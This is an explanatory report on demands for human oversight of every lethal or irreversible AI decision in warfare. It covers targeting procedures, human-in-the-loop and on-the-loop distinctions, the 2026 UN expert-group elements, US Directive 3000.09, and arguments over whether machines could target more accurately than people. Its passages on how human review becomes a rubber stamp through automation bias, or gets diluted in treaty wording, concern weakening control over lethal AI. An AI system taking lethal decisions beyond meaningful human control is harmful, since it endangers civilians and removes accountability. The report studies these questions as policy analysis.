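# Requiring Human Oversight of Every Lethal or Irreversible AI Decision, and Whether It Can Be Done

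## What would it mean to have 100% human oversight of lethal or irreversible AI decisions?

Human oversight of lethal or irreversible AI decisions is the principle that a person must take part in any decision by an AI system that could kill someone or cause other harm that can't be undone. Diplomats, soldiers and campaigners developed it mainly in arguments about autonomous weapons, which states have discussed at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. It now also comes up in discussions of software that proposes targets, cyberattacks and nuclear launch. Pope Leo XIV stated it in one of its broadest forms in May 2026, when he wrote in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems" (quoted in News Times, *Pope demands AI weapons be disarmed*, 2026).

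Armed forces are giving AI more of the work. Drawing on internal documents seen by Bloomberg, Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the US Department of Defense approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. In June, Tucker (2026) described a tool built on AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. An order to keep "100%" of such decisions under human oversight could mean several different things, and an army could satisfy some of them without changing much.

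### The steps of an attack

An attack has roughly six steps: someone finds an object, identifies it, selects it over other possible targets, gets approval to attack, strikes and assesses the result.

In a planned operation, these steps can involve a good deal of paperwork. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's process. Staff put an object on a list of candidate targets and check whether the intelligence about it is accurate and current. Reviewers then decide whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. If it passes, they move it to a list of validated targets, and a commander later approves a shorter list in order of priority. Just before firing, the crew must still obtain "positive identification", a reasonable certainty that what they are about to attack is a valid target. When a target turns up too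 late for this process, the same checks happen faster and in less detail, which NATO calls dynamic targeting.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies throughout. The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack require planners to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

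AI enters this sequence in two forms, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compared for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. It operates only while a mission is under way. An old example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a flying bomb that circles while looking for a target. After launch, the Harpy searches an area for radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation.

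A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve, and can be used at almost any point in the sequence. The US programme Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Another Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts operators when a person marked as a target arrives at a particular place. Other tools estimate the damage after a strike. Blanchard and Bruun think that AI support for the highest-level choices, such as what a campaign should achieve, is still more aspiration than practice.

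An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system kills nobody unless a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is the only safeguard, and can be a weak one. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves recommendations at high speed is in effect using decision support as an autonomous weapon. Some equipment can also be switched from one category to the other. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself.

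### In, on and out of the loop

The human's role is usually described in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until that person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a cleaner way to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop, which is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. A process with a person in the loop produces no decision without their contribution. A person on the loop can redirect the process, but it runs without them. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale of automation on which this difference looks like one small step. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.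 At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If the operator has fainted, the strike therefore happens at level six but not at level five.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compares the US military's terms with the "loop" terms. "Semi-autonomous" weapons roughly correspond to a human in the loop, and "operator-supervised" weapons to a human on the loop. Weapons the Pentagon calls simply "autonomous" need no further intervention after activation. Russia's V2U drone may belong in that last group, because Ukrainian intelligence says it can choose and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link.

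Whether a weapon has a human in the loop or on the loop depends on operating procedure as well as engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. That procedure puts a human in the loop, but a different one could remove the human without changing the aircraft.

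### Three readings of "100%"

Suppose a government adopts the rule. It could be promising a level of coverage, a level of accuracy or a chain of responsibility.

Coverage is the share of lethal or irreversible decisions that a human reviews before they take effect. The catch rate is the share of the machine's mistakes that the reviewer stops. Responsibility means that each outcome has an identifiable person who must answer for it. Oversight can be high on one of these and low on another. For example, a unit's software might propose 1,000 strikes, 20 of them mistaken.

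| Arrangement | Coverage | Catch rate | Is someone answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each strike within seconds and stops 2 of the mistakes | 100% | 10% | Yes |
| Software sends the 100 most doubtful strikes to an officer, who stops all 20 mistakes; the other 900 go ahead unreviewed | 10% | 100% | Yes |
| Weapons strike with no review, under a commander who must answer for the results | 0% | 0% | Yes |
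| Rotating reviewers check every strike and stop all 20 mistakes, but nobody records who approved what | 100% | 100% | No |

Critics worry most about the hurried officer. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" for every decision, but does so without real judgement, is in the loop but not overseeing anything. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), Manheim and Homewood call this a "veneer" of oversight on an essentially automatic process, and add that having a human in the loop of an autonomous weapon does not prevent its mistaken use. This can happen because people tend to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence, a habit known as automation bias, or because some reviewers lack the power to refuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists among the common assumptions about oversight that operators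 have the authority to decide and a working way to override the system.

A perfect catch rate is also not enough. A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 proposals would stop every mistake, but would also block 980 correct strikes and make the software useless. Anyone who quotes a catch rate should therefore also report how many sound proposals the reviewer rejected. The catch rate is also hard to calculate, because somebody has to know which strikes were mistaken, and in war that knowledge often comes late or never. Coverage is far easier to count, so people writing the rule may be tempted to require coverage and hope that accuracy follows.

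A commander can be legally responsible for a strike that no human reviewed. Blanchard and Bruun treat it as settled that legal responsibility rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine, whether the machine is an autonomous weapon or only gives advice. But responsibility can also fall on someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

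The opposite failure is a death for which no accountable person can be identified. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands" problem, in which designers, developers, trainers and users all shaped what a system did. The imaginary unit with no records has a simpler version of this problem. Its 980 correct strikes may still kill civilians, since proportionality permits some incidental harm, and a bereaved family could not learn who had judged that harm proportionate. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, a summary of the encyclical by the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB), treats accountability to a human person and human control of lethal force as separate requirements.

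### What counts as one decision

Coverage is the percentage of decisions that humans oversee, so calculating it requires defining what counts as one decision. That unit is whatever a human approves, which could be one shot, one target, one mission or a whole class of targets.

A commander might approve one mission in which a munition carrying 20 small guided warheads searches a square of countryside for armoured vehicles and strikes those it finds. If it strikes 20 vehicles, coverage by mission is 100%, because the commander reviewed the only mission, but coverage by target is 0%, because the commander reviewed none of the vehicles. Both figures are correct. If the commander had studied drone footage beforehand and marked five of the vehicles individually, coverage by target would have been 25%. If a general had approved "enemy armoured vehicles" as a class at the start of the war, coverage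 by class would be 100% for every such strike until the war ended.

According to Sari, both the commander and the munition selected those vehicles. To select is to choose among alternatives, and militaries do this in stages that narrow a large pool of candidates to a few. The commander chose the category and the area, and the munition then chose particular objects that matched. Sari argues that selection is never wholly automatic, even in a truly autonomous weapon, and that what matters is how the people and the machine divide the work.

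The UN expert group on autonomous weapons is trying to define that division. Under its working text of June 2026, a system can still count as an autonomous weapon when a human has set its potential targets or their characteristics. It does not count when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". A munition sent to hit any armoured vehicle in a given square is therefore autonomous, but one sent to hit the 20 vehicles now parked in a particular depot is not, because humans have already selected the targets.

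Many cases between those orders are uncertain. The Pentagon also allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a Just Security example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. Each tank it finds might or might not belong to the original formation, and no human has looked at any of them since they split up. Although a person selected the group, the swarm would be making 20 new identifications.

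The choice of unit matters, even though the weapon and the damage are the same either way. Baum and Laux accept that whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how one marks off the decision. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about a factory line with a human quality inspector, which a manager can describe as a machine with an outside overseer or as one larger system with a human in the loop. But they add that the choice affects how people run the system in practice, and in targeting there is a legal reason to prefer the finer unit. Sari shows that the duty to verify attaches to the actual person or object under attack. Even if rocket launchers are indisputably military objectives, someone still has to establish whether the shape in the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry, and approval of the mission comes too early to catch that error. Sari concludes that an operator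 cannot fully discharge the duty when activating the weapon, while the International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must do so then.

The unit can also be too small. A ship's gun may fire a long burst at one incoming missile, and requiring approval for each round would be absurd. For most purposes the sensible unit is the engagement, meaning one use of force against one target or group of targets, although the word "group" raises the problem of the scattered tanks again. A claim of 100% oversight has no definite meaning unless the unit is specified.

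### What makes a decision irreversible

A workable definition is that a decision is irreversible if it can foreseeably cause harm that nobody can undo. Killing is the clearest case, and the Pope's phrase "lethal or otherwise irreversible" implies that there are others. Blinding someone would also qualify, but wrecking an empty truck would not, since its owner can replace it.

Each lethal or irreversible decision has a point of no return, the last moment at which someone can still prevent the harm. Baum and Laux hold that the timing of a review matters only in relation to that moment. A review that comes hours after a decision can still correct it if it has not yet taken effect, but a review after that can improve only later decisions. A review of an irreversible decision therefore counts towards coverage only if it finishes before the point of no return.

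Read literally, the definition also includes decisions not to act. If a ship's defence system wrongly dismisses an incoming missile, the crew may die. Such a system dismisses harmless objects constantly, so people could not realistically review every dismissal. Another passage of the encyclical, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), is narrower. It concerns "the decision to use lethal force", which excludes inaction.

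If an operator can abort a strike in flight, the strike may not become irreversible until some time after launch. According to Just Security, a human pilot largely controlled early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, until the final dive. Until then the strike could be called off, so a review during the flight could still count as oversight. But the operator needs a working radio link to abort. The Switchblade could continue towards a selected target after losing its connection, so enemy jamming could make the strike irreversible earlier, perhaps without the operator's knowledge.

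Because the test is foreseeable harm, a cyberattack on a hospital is both lethal and irreversible if patients could die while the intensive-care monitors are down. This is true even though technicians can restore the files from backups and nobody fires a weapon in the ordinary sense. An intrusion confined to the billing records might count as reversible if the attacker had good grounds to believe it would stay there.

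Nobody disputes the harm a nuclear strike would do, but the point at which the decision becomes irreversible depends on how the weapon is delivered. A bomber crew can turn back until it releases its weapons, so a human can still reverse the order hours after giving it. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so any review of that decision has to finish before then.

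## Which laws, policies and proposals demand it, and what exactly do they require?

No treaty requires a human to approve every lethal decision that involves AI. No treaty yet regulates autonomous weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). Parliamentary researchers wrote it after a member of parliament asked them when a human's part in a decision amounts to effective and legally sufficient control over the use of force. They start from the position that these weapons are not unlawful in principle, and that anyone who uses one must obey international humanitarian law, as with any other weapon.

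International humanitarian law (IHL) is binding, and commanders cannot waive it even when they are short of time. Its main treaty rule on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. But IHL does not require a person to approve each target, so lawyers still disagree about how much of the decision those people may leave to a machine.

Beyond IHL, policies, draft texts and campaign demands seldom use the figure 100%. Words such as "any", "all" and "always" make a demand universal, while "appropriate" leaves the amount of oversight to whoever applies the rule. The kind of oversight demanded also matters. Austria's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that "Humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That demand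 has no exceptions, but a commander who chose where and when a weapon searches for targets could claim to be in control of it without approving any of the targets it strikes.

### What the expert group in Geneva agreed

The text with the widest support is a set of "elements" that a UN expert group adopted on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so any state can block wording it opposes. It had to draft elements of a possible "instrument" without deciding whether that would be a treaty or something weaker.

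The elements bind nobody. They went to a review conference of the treaty's members in November as material for whatever comes next.

They cover any system that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hours before the adoption, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. A missile battery with manual and automatic modes would therefore presumably be covered even when its crew approves every shot.

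In his other reading, the chair confirmed the June draft's distinction between a group of targets that people have chosen and a category whose members the weapon identifies itself. His example of a chosen group was a particular formation that the attackers had identified. He did not explain what happens if the formation then scatters.

The description also limits what the elements can require. An operator who approves each target is not using the ability that defines the category, so a rule requiring this approval would ban armed forces from using that ability at all. The group instead chose a two-tier approach, which prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. For the regulated systems, "human control" has to mean something other than approving each target.

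The elements mostly do not cover decision-support software. If a program proposes a house as a target and an officer orders the strike, a human has intervened, so the elements do not apply. EJIL: Talk! points out that earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" components, whereas the adopted wording covers weapons and components "operating together", which is looser. A sensor or an analysis program that might send data to an autonomous weapon could then count as part of one. But the text still does not cover an officer who clicks through a computer's suggestions all day and then sends piloted aircraft.

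### "Control and human judgement"

The provision on the human role changed during the last year of talks. The expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the draft of December 2025, said that "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons to comply with international law. By the end of the talks, the phrase was "control and human judgement". Presenting the adopted report a week later, the chair said the provision requires both, to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and that the text specifies how people exercise them.

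The order of those words was among the most contested points of the final session, according to the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). In the new order, "human" grammatically describes only the judgement. Portugal, Pakistan and other states objected that a machine might then supply the control by itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" to describe both nouns.

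A year earlier, Pakistan had defined human judgement as answering the legal questions: whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It defined human control as the ability to act on those answers, for example by starting or stopping an attack, or changing its method or target. Setting the area, duration and kinds of target beforehand also counts as control, so even a state that argued for the stronger phrase did not define it as approval of every strike.

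The December draft supports the same conclusion. It listed measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting its targets, duration, area and number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
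- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

None of these is a review of an individual target. A limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out "autonomously" implies that it will carry out some. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after 40 minutes would satisfy that measure even if nobody could call it back before then, so the draft did not require a human on the loop either.

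### What states took out

한겨레21 compared the published report with the June 2026 draft and found that many of the draft's safeguards were missing. The published version left out the limit on the number of autonomous engagements, a commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and a requirement to review later modifications.

It is less clear whether the clause on mission parameters survived. The weekly lists it as deleted, but Turkey was still commenting on a clause about mission parameters a few hours before the adoption. Either the clause was deleted that night or a reworded version survives.

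According to the transcript of 3 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing because delegations could not agree on its verb. He explained that some could not accept "shall" because it implies treaty language, but he thought "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He suggested that future negotiators might take up the paragraph. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, but neither blocked the text.

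Another deleted clause banned using a weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Israel argued that IHL requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already limited the weapons to lawful use. Austria's delegation was baffled, because the clause had long been in the draft without objection. If the United States is right, the deletion changes little in law, but it leaves commanders with a general instruction to obey the law instead of a concrete test.

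The words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" also disappeared. Russia, India and Israel had complained that some of these terms were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then supplied definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for that. Of the four losses, traceability may matter most for responsibility, because without such records an investigator may know which commander to question but not what the weapon did or why. Moon Ah-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the talks, made a similar complaint.

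The chair had also softened a provision on understanding the weapon. The December draft asked states to ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", through testing and training. In September the chair changed this to "can be understood", reasoning that understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could meet the new requirement by providing a good manual, even if the officer on duty had never read it.

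Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. It still counts the affirmation of human control and judgement as a gain and considers the text a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

### How Turkey and Russia read it

Before joining the consensus, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" of a weapon from launch to impact. Turkey also understood that a weapon may act autonomously, including to protect itself and to navigate, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised.

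Turkey went further, interpreting the word "must", which appears in several paragraphs, as reflecting only the obligations that each state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on precautions, and it did not accept that the paragraphs restate customary law binding on everyone.

Turkey's reading doesn't bind other states, but its view that constant direct control isn't required seems right. Nothing in the December draft required it, and the September changes generally loosened the text. Turkey was ruling out a demand that campaigners might later try to read into the elements.

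Russia would leave even more to each state. Its delegate told the treaty's members that human control is an important part of complying with IHL, but that each state should choose the "specific forms and methods". An army in which an officer confirms each target and an army in which a general approved the weapon could then both claim full compliance. Austria had this problem in mind when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

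### What the Red Cross and the campaigns want

Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", a standard that requires humans to understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The phrase had lost support in Geneva well before September, and the December draft used "context-appropriate" instead. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) listed a discussion with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title among the events for the final session.

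Both adjectives are vague. "Context-appropriate" allows the right amount of control to vary but leaves open who decides. "Meaningful" implies a minimum below which a human's presence doesn't count, so it would exclude an officer who approves strikes without looking at them. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control, and that a working understanding of the weapon is a key part of that control. Under IHL as most states read it, a commander can be answerable for a strike that nobody reviewed, but Stop Killer Robots would regard that accountability as hollow.

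Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the draft's paragraph on the human role and to ensure that only a human may change a weapon's targets or mission parameters. This would require less than human approval of every engagement. A weapon sent to attack artillery could not switch to lorries on its own, but it could fire on the guns without a human confirming each target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) prefers to specify what autonomous weapons may attack. Its working paper for the final session proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military "by nature". Tanks and missile launchers qualify, but a farmhouse does not, because it is a military objective only while soldiers are using it. The restriction would exclude targets whose status depends on the circumstances, for which a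 machine's classification is most likely to be out of date. The ICRC has also called for limits on where, for how long and on what scale the weapons operate.

If states adopted the ICRC's proposal, a human would have to select the target in every attack aimed at people, with no qualifier such as "appropriate" to weaken the requirement. But an autonomous weapon could still find and destroy an occupied tank, killing its crew, without anyone reviewing that particular strike. The proposal therefore sets strict limits on targets but does not require human approval of every lethal strike.

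The ICRC (2026) paper also asked states to keep the draft's four paragraphs of prohibitions. At least two were not kept in full. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing, and the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects is missing from the published report.

### "Appropriate levels" in the United States

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. Its central requirement is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let the people who command and operate them use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when applying force.

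This sentence requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgement, and a separate provision requires those who use them to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Neither requires anyone to approve a target, although journalists often misread the first as a rule that a human must be in the loop. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. It also distinguished judgement over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. On this view, a commander who decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon may already have exercised enough judgement.

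The directive sets some firmer conditions. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or seek further operator input.

Most of the scrutiny comes long before any strike, when the Pentagon decides whether to build the weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it reaches the troops. Each review covers a type of weapon, so one favourable review could cover thousands of strikes over many years.

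Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and certain human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a ship or base against a sudden attack. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

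A directive is binding inside the department, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Pentagon ordered a revision in June 2026. The 2023 definitions were still the ones under discussion in late July, when Just Security argued for updating them instead of overhauling them. A new edition could drop or tighten the word "appropriate". It could also exempt more weapons without changing the sentence that contains that word.

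Some members of Congress want limits that the Pentagon could not change by itself. In the Senate, Mark Kelly has put forward S. 4682, Adam Schiff the HALO Act and Elissa Slotkin the AI Guardrails Act. The House has the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (H.R. 9729), which contains exceptions but also calls for a check on targets that does not rely on AI. Under ordinary approval rules, an officer may see only the software's label and its confidence score. If the software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, that officer will probably make the same mistake. A separate source of information gives the officer some chance of noticing the error. Proposals like these, if they are enacted at all, often pass as part of the annual defence authorisation act.

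### The texts compared

The broadest demands have the least legal force. In the table, the last column gives the reading of "100%" that each text best supports.

| Text | Unit of decision | Binding force | Exceptions or waivers | Reading of "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papal encyclical, May 2026 | Each lethal or irreversible decision | Moral teaching only | None in the sentence itself | Coverage |
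| IHL | Each attack | Binding law | No general waiver, but many duties extend only to what is feasible | Responsibility, with a duty to verify targets |
| CCW elements, September 2026 | The use of a weapon, which may include many targets | None | None by name, but Turkey and Russia leave much to each state | Responsibility |
| ICRC proposal | Each target if it is a person; otherwise a bounded operation | None unless states adopt it | Weapons may attack objects that are military by nature, including crewed ones | Coverage of attacks aimed at people |
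| "Meaningful human control", as Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch demand | Each use of force | None unless states adopt it | None in the general demand | Responsibility backed by real oversight |
| US Directive 3000.09 | A type of weapon at review, then its use by a commander | Binding within the Pentagon | Several exempt classes; a waiver for urgent need | Responsibility |

None of these texts specifies what share of the machine's errors human reviewers must catch. The closest is the request in the December draft from Geneva that states prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The duty to verify targets under international humanitarian law is a standard of effort, so an army can meet it and still miss most of the machine's errors.

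## Why require a human decision if a machine might make fewer mistakes?

Suppose that 2 of every 100 strikes are wrongful when a machine chooses the targets, and 5 of every 100 when a human does. A strike is wrongful here if it hits someone or something the law protects, or does excessive harm to civilians. Requiring a human to decide would then lead to three more wrongful strikes per 100. Supporters of the requirement have to justify that increase or show that the comparison is mistaken.

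The figures are hypothetical, but even opponents of autonomous weapons take seriously the possibility that machines could make fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, noted in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that if robots could comply with international humanitarian law better than people, states might even be obliged to use them.

### The case for letting the machine decide

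The best-known defence of the idea that a machine might make fewer mistakes is *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. It begins with the failings of soldiers, citing a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. When asked whether they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would.

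Arkin argues that a robot could do better than a person for several reasons. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, even if the delay gets it destroyed. It feels no fear or anger. It can have better sensors and combine information from many sources faster. It could also monitor the soldiers it works with and report their abuses. And it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes. Arkin thinks it helped cause the American warship USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

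Arkin (2013), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues that if robots obeyed the law better than soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's earlier position that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided bombs.

*The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later defence, appeals to a duty towards one's own soldiers. A remotely piloted drone protects its operator from death, but an autonomous weapon would also protect soldiers from the psychological and moral harm of killing. Heller (2023), another later defender, attacks an assumption behind nearly every critique, that a weapon is unacceptable because it isn't human. He rejects the view of some critics that killing in war requires a combatant who can suffer and risk sacrifice, and the view of others that obeying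 the law takes human understanding and compassion. Schwarz and Renic (2025) criticised his article in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, and he answered his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

The survey Arkin cites shows that soldiers behave badly, but it doesn't measure how often they choose the wrong target, and it includes no machines to compare them with. Arkin was also more cautious than his reputation suggests. In 2013 his laboratory had only a prototype tested in simulation. He expected machines to surpass soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime. But AI has improved a great deal since then, so it would be unwise to base a permanent rule on the assumption that machines will always be worse.

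A better reply is that an army can have most of these advantages without letting the machine decide. The philosopher Peter Asaro points out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that a remote operator is also out of danger, and so under less pressure to shoot first. If software can distinguish civilians from combatants better than people can, it can advise the people who decide. Of the advantages on Arkin's list, only speed clearly requires the machine to act alone. But advice helps only if people take it. In the example, a human who always followed the machine would make 2 mistakes per 100, and one who always ignored it would make 5.

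### Dignity

Heyns accepted that machines might one day target better than people, and still opposed letting them decide. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, distinguished between whether machines can target properly and whether they should hold the power of life and death. His case against giving them that power runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to dignity, which includes being taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. Enemy soldiers keep this right even when the law allows an attacker to kill them.
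2. Respecting it requires that a human being consider whether the killing is really necessary, and bear the moral cost.
3. A machine cannot do this, because it has no understanding of what a life is or what it means to end one.
4. A machine that decides by itself to kill someone therefore wrongs that person, even if the person is a lawful target.

Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. A legislature that imposes one decides in advance that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die, so no judge considers whether a particular person should. Someone who programs or activates an autonomous weapon likewise decides about people in the abstract. Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, even though shooting it down might save people on the ground.

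He thinks victims would also lose a chance of mercy. A human attacker may judge an attack lawful and still decide against it. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. A machine built to use all the force the law allows would have shot it down. The comparison of 2 mistakes with 5 counts only wrongful strikes, so it leaves out the lawful strikes that a human would have chosen not to make.

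Nobody knows how many such strikes there are. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians dispute the figure. Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to train people to fight, but if it is roughly right, it also suggests that many people lived because someone chose not to shoot.

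The dignity argument's main difficulty is that armies already kill people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew may shell a map reference without knowing who is there, so if dignity rules out autonomous weapons, it would seem to rule out artillery too. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, and so cannot make one morally worse than the other.

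Heyns can answer that an officer decided the shelling was necessary. He requires human deliberation "somewhere in the decision-making loop", though not for every release of force. This standard permits artillery, but it also permits some autonomous weapons. He describes one he might accept, which would enter a building and kill a particular commander whom a human has already identified. He is troubled by activating a weapon without knowing the circumstances in which it will kill, but such knowledge is a matter of degree.

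*Crimes of Dispassion* offers a different reply, that autonomous weapons also dehumanise the people who use them by making killing routine and eroding moral restraint. That may be true, but Arkin worried about the same "numbed killing" among the operators of remotely piloted drones, who do make the decision themselves.

Heyns designed the dignity argument to hold even if machines make fewer mistakes. He accepts that a ban could lead to more deaths, but replies that we also forbid torture when it might save lives. The comparison is imperfect because a ban on torture spares the prisoner, while under a ban on autonomous killing the soldier still dies, by a human decision. The three extra wrongful strikes also kill people who had no part in the fighting, so a villager living near the target could reasonably prefer the machine.

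Many people nevertheless share Heyns's intuition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Public opinion has some legal relevance because a long-standing clause of IHL appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) treats whether that conscience can allow computers to replace human decisions on the use of force as a fundamental question. But *Beyond Killer Robots* also cites earlier research in which some of the opposition depended on expected results, and that part might fade if machines proved more accurate.

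### The duty to deliberate

Asaro thinks IHL already requires human judgement. His first premise is that its rules need interpretation. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and ICRC guidance gives three tests for this. The act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm in one step, and be meant to support one side against the other. A farmer who shoots at looters does not meet the third test, so he stays protected, but a drone's camera may show only an armed man firing. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the military value of a target changes from day to day and no formula converts it into civilian lives.

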